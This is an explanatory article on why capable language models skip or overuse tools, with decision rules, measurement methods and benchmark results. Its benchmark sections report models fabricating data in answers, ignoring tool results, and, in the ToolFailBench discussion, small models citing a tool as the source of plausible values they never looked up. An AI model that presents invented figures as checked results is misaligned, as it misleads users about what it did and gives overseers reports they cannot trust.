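# Tool underuse in capable language models and the effect of explicit prompting

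## What happens when a language model is offered a tool?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others train such models on very large collections of writing and sell access to them. A model's knowledge of the world stops where its training data stops. Most models can also output little besides text, so a model cannot send an email by itself.

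Tools get around both limits. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function of a program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by writing the function's name and inputs. Some tools gather information (a search engine, a clock), some change things (an email sender, a file editor), and some compute (a calculator). A model that uses tools to observe or change its surroundings counts as an agent.

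A model with a tool does not always use it. For example, a model with a search engine may answer from what it learned in training instead of searching. This is tool underuse if the model can't reliably do the task without the tool. The opposite fault is tool overuse, in which the model calls a tool for a task it can do reliably without one.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chat application for the current version of a software library, ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. The library was at version 4.2 in the spring of 2026, and its maintainers released version 5.0 in September. The application's developer has given the model a search tool.

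The developer describes that tool with a name (such as `web_search`), a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which formally lists the inputs, or arguments, the tool accepts. Here the schema would list one required argument, the search query. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, Anthropic's servers combine these definitions with the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, with the definitions in "a syntax the model has been trained on".

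So the model receives only a few lines of text about a tool, and none of its code. Anthropic therefore calls a detailed description "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool. In its example of a tool that looks up share prices, the poor description is only "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good one adds which exchanges the tool covers, what it returns and what it leaves out. It also adds guidance on when to call the tool, which is when a user asks for the current or most recent price of a stock.

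Next, the model writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. Here, those are `web_search` and a query that includes the library's name. Writing the request does not run the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own".

The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool. It reads the model's request, carries out the search and adds the result to the conversation as text. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may answer or call the tool again with a better query. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Lambert's textbook chapter on how developers train models for this, *Tool Use and Function Calling*, shows the entire loop in nine lines of code. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own machines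 and sends the developer the finished answer with a record of the searches.

The harness can ensure that the search result is in the model's context, but what the model writes next may still contradict it.

### The choice to call

By default, the model chooses whether to call a tool, though "chooses" is shorthand for a computation that Hallie (2026) describes in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Software first splits the text into tokens, pieces of roughly a word or less, each with its own number. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one of the most likely, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. The model produces answers, tool calls and reasoning in this same way.

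A tool call therefore starts in the same way as any other output. The model emits a marker that opens the call. If it starts writing an answer instead and finishes it, no call takes place. No separate step in this loop determines beforehand whether the question needs a search. The model can also mix the two kinds of output. For example, when asked about the weather, Claude may write that it will check before it emits the call.

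By default, models learn even the format of a tool call from training. In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added made-up fields to their calls for a file-editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. When Opus 4.8 continued one user's session, it made this error about 20% of the time. A strict setting, which blocks any token that would break the schema, eliminated the error in Ronacher's runs. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness that accepted such errors, but this is a guess from outside the company. The strict setting controls only the format of a call, so a model can still make no call at all.

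Developers who don't want to leave the matter to the model can take the choice away. Each request to a Claude model carries a setting with four possible values:

- `auto`, the default whenever tools are present: the model may call a tool or not.
- `any`: the model must call one of the tools.
- `tool`: the model must call the particular tool that the developer names.
- `none`: the model can't call any tool.

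OpenAI has equivalents for all four modes, and Google Cloud's *Class Mode (2.7.0)* lists AUTO, ANY and NONE. When a call is required, Anthropic writes the start of the reply itself, so the reply begins inside a tool call and the model cannot reason first. Skipped calls are therefore a problem of the default mode. Requiring a call prevents them, but the requirement applies to every question sent with it, including easy ones, and several of Anthropic's newest models do not support the setting.

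Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a rule of thumb for the default mode. Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and it answers directly for stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversational turns. Wording in the system prompt can make tool calls more or less likely. The rule is hard to apply to the library question because a version number looks like a stable fact, but the one in the training data is now out of date.

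### Thinking, effort and model tiers

Many current models write reasoning text, which developers call thinking, before an answer or the next tool call. This text stays in the context while the model works, so it affects every later token just as a file or a search result does. On the library question, the model might write that versions change often and that its training ended months ago, which would make a search much more likely. But it might instead write "the current version is 4.2", which gives it an answer before any search, so more thinking doesn't necessarily lead to more tool calls.

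Developers can use a related control, the effort setting, to raise or lower how much a model does on a request. Claude models have up to five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the setting covers all of the output, including thinking, tool calls and the final text. Lower effort brings "fewer and terser tool calls", though the setting isn't a hard budget. Hallie writes that the level is sent with the request as one more input, and that the model learned during training how to behave at each level. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a narrower setting, defining reasoning effort as guidance on how much the model thinks.

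Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, is more likely to skip a search when it runs at a low effort setting in long agent prompts. The company gives no figure for the increase.

Haiku is one of several tiers. Developers sell models in ranges, from large and expensive to small and fast, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current ones:

| Model | Intended use | Speed | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Default effort |
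|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning, long agent tasks | Moderate | $8 / $40 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Long coding and knowledge work | Moderate | $4 / $20 | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A balance of speed and intelligence | Fast | $2 / $10 | High |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume work such as sorting and extraction | Fastest | From $0.10 / $0.50 | Medium |

The top tier costs 80 times as much per token as the bottom one, at the lowest Haiku price. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Anthropic trains every tier for the same kinds of work, and the tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle. OpenAI's range is similar. Astra is the most capable model, OpenAI describes Sol as close to Astra at a lower cost, and Terra is the fast and efficient one. "Large and slow" is a loose label, though, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rates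 that model's speed as "Fast".

Tier, thinking and effort are separate variables, but in practice they tend to change together. A developer who compares Fable with Haiku at their default settings is also comparing high effort with medium. The developer can't remove this difference by turning thinking off, because it is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol to none. So when a large model calls a tool more or less often than a small one, size is only one of the possible reasons.

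### Four ways the library question can go

OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, the date its training knowledge ends, so its training doesn't cover a version released in September. A developer can add the new information to the context, and the model will use it for that request, but the model itself doesn't change.

In the good case, the model searches, finds version 5.0 and its release date, and answers 5.0. The call was needed, and the model bases its answer on the result.

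The model may also answer 4.2 without using the tool. This is the plainest form of underuse, and the user is unlikely to notice it because the answer reads as fluently as the correct one, no error message appears, and 4.2 was correct in the spring. If the maintainers had released nothing since then, the same behaviour would have produced a correct answer. Researchers who want to count such cases therefore need to decide when a model needs a tool, which they generally judge by how well it does without one.

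The model may also ignore the result of a search: it receives a page that gives 5.0 as the current version and still answers 4.2. This failure is easy to miss because the record of the conversation contains a search. The usual simple measure, the call rate, is the share of tasks on which the model makes at least one tool call, so it counts an ignored result the same as one the model uses. The user may be worse off than with no search, because an application that displays its searches makes the wrong number look checked.

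Last, suppose the user asks an easier question, such as what the first digit in a version number like 5.0 stands for. The model would get this right from memory, so searching anyway and giving the same answer is overuse. The user still gets a correct answer but waits longer for it, and the developer pays for the extra text and, with some search tools, for each search. Anthropic advises developers that general-knowledge questions, summaries and translations don't need a tool.

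Fixing one of these faults can worsen another. If a developer pushes a model to search more, it will correct some of the outdated 4.2 answers but also run more unnecessary searches, such as looking up what a digit means. Pushing it to search more won't stop it from ignoring results, because in those cases it has already called the tool.

### How models learned to call tools

Attempts to connect neural networks to other programs go back to about 2015, according to Lambert. Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues presented in 2023, set the pattern for many later systems. It could use a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translation system and a calendar. In the basic scheme, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the tool's output replaced the call in the middle of the sentence, so "It is check_weather()" became "It is sunny". Many other groups tried to do without training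 and put a few worked examples of tool use in the prompt. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reports more than 340 experiments in which researchers at Google tested this approach. In almost all settings, the models did no better with tools than without, even on questions about obscure subjects or with difficult arithmetic, and some methods used up to ten times as much text. The experiments used Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3 without specific training in tool use, so they are weak evidence about the models on sale now.

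Jacovi thought training was the more promising route, and developers took it. Lambert describes three methods. First, example conversations containing tool calls teach the model the format and which tool fits which request. Training on preferences between better and worse conversations can then improve the model's decision whether to call a tool or answer directly. For longer tasks, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through the whole task with real or simulated tools and receives a reward if it succeeds. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools in the middle of their reasoning, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*.

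This learning can be quite specific to particular tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for a few, such as a command line and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those definitions. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools.

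## When should a model call a tool, and how is underuse measured?

Whether a model should search for the library's current version depends on how likely it is to be right with and without the search, and on what an error and a search each cost. Write *m* for the chance of being right from memory, *t* for the chance of being right with the tool, *L* for the loss from an error and *k* for the cost of the call, in the same units as the loss. Answering from memory loses (1 − m) × L on average. Calling the tool loses (1 − t) × L through the errors that remain, plus k for the call. Calling is better when its total is smaller, which simplifies to:

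(t − m) × L > k

In other words, the model should call when the gain in accuracy, times the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the call.

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time when it uses a search engine, and we assign a penalty of 1 to each error and 0.05 to each search. Searching then lowers the expected penalty when the model would answer correctly from memory less than 90% of the time.

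Suppose a model answers 80% of such questions correctly from memory but acts as if the figure were 93%. At 93%, a search would gain only 0.02, less than the penalty for searching, so the model skips it. The actual gain would be 0.15. The model loses an average of 0.20 per question by answering from memory and would have lost 0.10 by searching, so its overconfidence adds 0.10 to its average loss. A stronger model that is right 94% of the time also skips the search, but correctly, because it loses 0.06 per question instead of the 0.10 it would lose by searching.

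Both models have a call rate of zero on these questions, so a low call rate alone does not show underuse. The right choice also depends on the penalty for errors and the quality of the tool. If the penalty for an error is 10 instead of 1, a model should search whenever its answers from memory are right less than 94.5% of the time, so the stronger model should search as well. If the penalty is 1 again but a poor search engine brings accuracy to only 82%, the threshold falls to 77% and even the weaker model should answer from memory.

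### Needing help and getting it

The rule compares the outcomes with and without the tool for the same question, but a model in ordinary use produces only one of them. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore ran seven models under three conditions, with no tool, with a required call, and with a free choice. They distinguish need (whether the model falls short of an acceptable score without the tool) from utility (how much the tool changes the score).

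The difference between needing a tool and benefiting from it is large in practice. In one task, models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and another model graded the facts. Without search, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell short on 350 of them. Searching improved its score on only 44% of those 350 and lowered its score on 32% of the 150 it already described well. Studies usually define tool underuse by need, so some of the calls they count as missing would not have helped.

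The same task also shows that call rate alone is a poor measure of how well a model uses search. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the entities, close to the 39% for which searching turned out to help, but its problem was mostly that it searched for the wrong ones. It scored 0.85, the same as with no search at all, and would have scored 0.94 by searching for the right 39%. The 0.94 is a ceiling, because it takes the better of two answers after grading and so counts lucky runs as gains. Mistral Small 3.1's problem was that it never searched. It scored 0.70, and compulsory searching would have raised that to 0.83, but would have raised GPT-5.5's score only to 0.86.

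A model cannot look up its own accuracy on a new question, so it has to act on an estimate. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, split the choice into an estimate of how likely the model is to solve the task by itself and a threshold, α. The model works alone if the estimate reaches α and calls a tool otherwise. The decision rule sets α at t − k/L, which is 0.90 in the example above. Two models with identical estimates can use tools differently if their thresholds differ.

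Wang, Qian and colleagues base the threshold on the agent's ability rather than on costs. They argue that an agent should call a tool only when it cannot reliably do the task itself, because it won't get better at tasks it hands over. This is a reason to discourage needless calls during training, but it matters less once a model is deployed, since its weights don't change between requests. For the user, a nearly free tool that adds a few points of accuracy is worth calling even if the model could have managed without it.

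### Who decides that a tool is necessary?

The simplest way to count missing and needless calls is to have people, or a strong model acting as judge, decide in advance which questions need a tool, so that the labels are the same for every model. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. The requests that needed a tool came from a collection that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote from plugin descriptions. The rest were common-sense questions and other instructions that a model should manage alone. After people checked both groups, the researchers asked each model to answer yes or no when asked if it needed a tool. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) extends the test to more varied situations, again with human review of every question.

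Fixed labels are fine where whether to call a tool doesn't depend on the model. Today's share price, for instance, isn't in any model's training data. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also tests requests for which a call is wrong for any model. If a user asks for music on Spotify without naming the song, the model should ask which song the user means.

Whether a model needs a tool to calculate 504 × 61 depends on the model. One model multiplies such numbers correctly every time and another often makes mistakes, so any single label of "tool needed" or "tool not needed" will be wrong for one of them. The same goes for a moderately obscure fact. The decision is hard in these cases, and a benchmark made of share prices and common-sense questions mostly leaves them out.

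Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, put this yes-or-no question to four small models before letting them answer. Compared with giving the models the task alone, this changed whether they called the tool on 18% to 49% of the items, depending on the model and the subject. Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" for all 817 factual questions and then made no calls, although it had failed 28% of them at least once in ten attempts without a tool. A yes-or-no test is therefore a poor measure of how often a model skips tools in ordinary use.

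### Ten attempts without the tool

Cheng and colleagues instead define necessity separately for each model. They give the model a question ten times without any tool, at temperature 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They count the tool as necessary for that question unless all ten answers are correct.

This test is strict. A model that answers a question correctly with probability m is correct in all ten independent runs with probability m¹⁰. If it is right 80% of the time, the question has an 89% chance of counting as needing the tool. That chance falls to 50% at about 93% accuracy and 10% at 99%. The stronger model in the earlier example, which was right 94% of the time and correctly skipped the search, would be counted as underusing the tool on 46% of its questions.

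More runs make the test even stricter. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic questions that needed a calculator rose from 26% with five runs to 32% with ten and 35% with fifteen. Changing the temperature had less effect. The share was 30% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.9. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser test, in which a model tries each question once without tools and is counted as needing the tool if it fails.

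Choosing the number of runs means deciding how reliable is reliable enough, so no single number is correct. Under the decision rule, the choice should depend on how serious an error would be and how good the tool is. Ten runs would suit a calculator that takes almost no time or compute, in an application where mistakes are serious. They would suit a slow, mediocre search engine much less. Neither test measures how well the model does with the tool, which matters more for search than for arithmetic because a search can return the same popular misconception that caused the model's error.

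### What four small models did

The four models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. The figure before the "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All four are smaller and older than the models leading developers now sell, so the results are better evidence about how to measure underuse than about how common it is today.

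Cheng and colleagues generated 4,000 arithmetic problems, including 21 + 59, 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers, and offered a calculator. For facts, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and offered a search tool. After the ten runs without tools, they gave each model every question again with the tool available and recorded whether the model called it. They also trained probes on the models' internal activations to look for the source of the errors.

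Depending on the model, tool use did not match need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. These percentages weight missed and needless calls equally. Qwen3-8B had a mismatch of 41.7% on arithmetic, but the figure would have been 14% if it had never used the calculator. On TruthfulQA, all four models would have had a lower mismatch if they had never searched. Never searching could still have been the worse policy, because a missed call can lose more than a needless one. With the values from the worked example, a needless call on a question that the model always gets right loses 0.10, while a skipped call on a question that it gets right one time in five loses 0.70.

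The counts behind the mismatch figures are more informative. Dividing the calls by the number of questions in each group gives the following rates:

| Model | Task | Share of questions needing the tool | Overall call rate | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 14% | 49% | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 21% | 18% | 30% | 15% |
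| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 41% | 19% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 52% | 28% | 25% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 26% | 22% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 31% | 36% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28% | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 27% | 20% | 26% | 17% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator at almost the same overall rate. But the Llama model needed it about twice as often, so it missed 1,204 calls, compared with 581 for Qwen3-4B. The shares in the third column also depend on the researchers' choice of problems. About a quarter of the arithmetic set was easy, and including more sums like 21 + 59 would have made every model appear to need the calculator less often.

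An underuse rate also depends on its denominator. Qwen3-8B failed to call the calculator on 140 problems where the tool was needed. That is 3.5% of all the problems, 7% of those it answered without the calculator, and 24% of those on which it needed the calculator. All three could be called "the underuse rate", but only the last estimates the chance that the model will skip the tool when it needs it.

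*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of the second kind for questions that take several searches to answer. It splits an agent's work into steps. A search is unnecessary if the model can answer that step's question from memory, and a step without a search counts as under-searching if the model's output for that step is wrong. Unlike the ten-run test, this measure covers longer tasks, but it also counts some errors that come from bad reasoning and that no search would have fixed.

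### Threshold and discrimination

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B both miss most of the calculator calls they need. Qwen3-4B's calls still depend on need to some extent, since it is twice as likely to call the calculator when it needs it as when it doesn't. Llama-3.2-3B calls slightly more often when it doesn't need the calculator, so its calls have almost nothing to do with need.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each fault its own number. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to the question of when language models should act. Let H be the call rate when the tool is needed and F the call rate when it is not. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

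d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures discrimination, or how well the model's calls match its need for the tool. It is zero if the model calls equally often whether or not it needs the tool. The second, c, measures where the threshold for calling lies. A positive c means the model is biased against calling, and a negative c means the opposite.

The arithmetic rates in the table give d′ = 0.8 and a threshold of c = −0.3 for Qwen3-8B, 0.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B, 0.4 and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.2 and 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen3-8B is therefore the only eager model, although it needed the calculator least. Llama-3.2-3B was reluctant even though it needed the calculator on more than half of the problems. Reluctance, meaning a positive c, is sensible when a tool is expensive or seldom needed.

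Some of the poor discrimination may come from the labels. Under the ten-run test, a problem that a model solves 95% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled as needing the calculator, though it hardly differs from problems labeled as not needing it. Mixing such borderline cases into both groups brings H and F closer together and lowers d′. But this mixing can't easily explain why Llama-3.2-3B calls *less* often when it needs the calculator.

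The benefit of lowering the threshold is limited by how well the model distinguishes problems that need the tool from those that don't. Suppose Qwen3-4B kept its own d′ on arithmetic but adopted Qwen3-8B's threshold. By the formulas above, its call rate would rise to about 70% when it needs the calculator and 51% when it doesn't. It would make about 335 of the calls it now misses, but also about 1,130 more needless ones. That is worthwhile for a free calculator but may not be for a search that costs money and takes several seconds. If Llama-3.2-3B called more often, it would add needless calls at least as fast as useful ones, and it would do about as well calling at random or on every problem.

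A model's threshold for calling a tool can also differ between tools. Qwen3-8B had a low threshold for the calculator and made 76% of the calls it needed, but it had a high threshold for search and made only 32%. A developer therefore can't learn much about whether a model will search by testing it with a calculator.

Other studies have found that d′ and the threshold can change separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether agents hold back on tasks they should not carry out. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and the threshold shifted towards acting. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, the threshold shifted in the same direction while d′ barely changed, at 1.27 and 1.32, so the newer model acted more readily but was hardly better at distinguishing when it should.

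Prompts seem mainly to shift a model's threshold for calling a tool. Sun and colleagues found that telling models to use tools sparingly reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests.

A model that calls tools too often can also have a threshold fault. In another paper titled *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on the questions from *When2Call*. The models usually called a tool when they should, but also on many requests when they should not. The researchers compared the internal signals for and against a call and found that every model was still biased towards calling when the two were equal. The signals for calling were weaker on needless calls than on justified ones,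 so they partly distinguished the two. Cancelling the constant bias raised accuracy on the no-call requests by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six models, with little loss of correct calls.

Training can overcorrect and make models too reluctant to call tools. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara found that the simplest method could do this when they trained models on their benchmark's examples mixed with ordinary instruction data.

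## How common is underuse, and how does it compare with overuse?

Models in recent tests skipped between 0% and about 80% of the tool calls they needed. They called tools on between 0% and 98% of the tasks that required none. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests rather than the models, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks and prompts were used.

### Skipped calls

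Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 tasks require a tool and 50 control tasks don't. A typical task that requires a tool asks for a company's current price-to-earnings ratio. The control tasks ask about concepts, such as how to calculate a ratio. The tool is a mock-up that returns an invented value, chosen to differ from the one a model probably saw in training. A model is therefore very unlikely to guess the value, and if it calls the tool but ignores the result and answers from memory, its number will be different.

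Soni distinguishes four failures:

- Tool-Skip: the model makes no valid call on a task that requires one.
- Result-Ignore: the model calls the tool, but its answer doesn't use the returned data.
- Output-Fabrication: the model calls the tool, but its answer adds invented data that the tool didn't return.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use: the model calls a tool on a control task.

A rule-based program and two language models label each response, and the majority decides. These are the results for ten of the models, in percent:

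| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Fabricated data | Needless call (controls) | Correct without a call (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast Reasoning | 84.1 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
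| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use, 86.33%, though its lead over the next two models could be chance. The median model skipped the tool call on 19% of the tasks that required one. Skipping was the most common failure on these tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored results more often. On the controls, 17 of the 19 models made needless calls at most 1.6% of the time, while the two Llama models made them most of the time. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size, but Qwen's accuracy on the controls was 89 percentage points higher.

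Underuse is therefore much more common than overuse on this benchmark, but the prompts helped produce that result. The finance prompt tells models not to answer from memory when a user asks for a specific value, and lists the kinds of conceptual question for which they should not call a tool. Both faults might well be more common with less explicit rules. However, Tool-Skip is broader than underuse because it includes refusals and calls that a model wrote as ordinary text, which the harness never ran. Both judging models also count a call to the wrong tool as a skip.

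Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, made no working tool calls on the required tasks. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values, so a user would think the model had looked them up. Mistral's result may be partly due to the software that parses its calls.

Most models ignored a tool's result less often than they skipped a call. Models outside the Llama family ignored results on 0.7% to 5.5% of the required tasks. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 30.4% of them, or 38% of those on which it made a call. The rate also varied by field. Judged by the rule-based program alone, which is stricter than the majority label, the other 17 models had a median rate of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values may compete with the tool's figures.

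A model can also skip a check that its instructions clearly call for. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), Bronder gave Qwen3-32B tables of five candidates and asked which one, if any, could be shown to be the only one that qualified. One field that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. Bronder told the model that this meant unknown, not false, prohibited assumptions, gave the field's exact location, and allowed one call to look it up. The model called the tool in 469 of 512 first responses, but in 33 (6.4%) it named a candidate without checking. In one of these, the model noted in its reasoning that the missing field could change the result, then treated the field as a "no".

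The failure was inconsistent across runs of the same prompt. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of the two runs. A developer who tests each prompt once would miss many such failures.

Bronder then restarted all 33 cases from the point where the claim had appeared and supplied a tool response. The model withdrew the claim every time the response contained a value that undermined it, and kept the claim every time the value supported it. A response of the same length with no information had no effect. So in these cases the model could use the missing evidence correctly and had only failed to fetch it.

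The 6.4% is specific to this set-up. In an earlier experiment with 64 similar tasks, Qwen3-32B made 21 unsupported claims (33%). Eleven of them were correct by luck, so scoring only accuracy would have missed more than half. When a controller program detected these claims and fetched the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong answers. Google's Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, but every task needed a call, so the result doesn't show whether the model calls the tool only when needed or every time.

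### Search in commercial products

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured underuse and overuse of search in commercial models that used their vendors' search tools. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which was probably too recent for the models' training data, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about widely known facts.

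Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, or 20%. Searching more would have helped, since it chose the right option on 38 of those 39. On 90 of the 152 questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" even though it could have searched. Its system prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, which may have discouraged it from searching. But Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and still searched on most news questions. GPT-5 mini never received it, because the test code left it out.

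Some of the apparent good judgement of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast came from responding to cues in the wording. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the 200 general questions did. The researchers scored each model's handling of the news questions from −1 to 1, and these two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a cue but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. A request for the "current" version of a software library contains this kind of cue, but many questions about facts that have changed don't.

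The study didn't give usable search rates for two other products, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its method of detecting searches was faulty for Gemini and unverified for Claude.

### Needless calls

Overuse looks much more common in mathematics. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model that solved it in at least half of these attempts and as complex otherwise. The researchers then offered a Python interpreter, a tool that runs code. These are some of the results:

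| Model | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with tool | Accuracy on complex problems, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% → 95% | 11% → 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98% → 86% | 12% → 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 99% → 94% | 9% → 20% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95% → 90% | 26% → 55% |
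| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98% → 92% | 13% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | 99% → 98% | 8% → 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 89% → 39% | 23% → 9% |

Averaged over the groups of models, models made 0.93 tool calls per simple problem and only slightly more per complex one, so most barely adjusted how often they called tools to how much they needed them. The table also shows underuse on the problems each model usually failed, where GPT-5.2 made one call per five problems and GLM-4.6 made one per ten.

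The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. GLM-4.6 called the tool in at most about a tenth of its attempts at complex problems, yet its accuracy on them rose by 28 points, so something other than the calls must explain most of the gain. Part of the gain may come from how the problems were sorted. If a model has bad luck in its eight attempts at a problem, that problem is classed as complex, and new attempts will tend to go better with or without a tool. The same effect exaggerates the losses on simple problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's results are even more doubtful. They imply that it solved 36% of these problems without a tool, less than half the figure for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests a fault in the test.

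The researchers also found that when none of the offered tools was relevant, the leading models correctly left them alone 80.2% of the time on average, and the open models 62.5%. Calling a tool in these cases is an error regardless of how much the model knows, since the tool couldn't have helped. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related form of overuse, in which models search repeatedly for answers to questions that have none.

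Zeng and colleagues give two causes for overuse, one of which is that models misjudge what they can do. They ran each problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how often the models could solve it. When given tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it had solved more than 80% of the time without them. But Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they had solved less than 20% of the time, so misjudgement can cause underuse too. Training ReTool-32B to prefer solutions with few calls reduced its calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy by 3 points.

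The other cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. If the reward doesn't penalize calls, any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies making one. As Qwen2.5-7B trained under such a reward, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. When the researchers added a penalty of 0.05 per call, the trained model made two-thirds fewer calls and lost about one point of accuracy. This is good evidence about mathematics with a Python tool, but the study didn't test whether the same rewards make models search too much.

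### What an unneeded tool does to the answer

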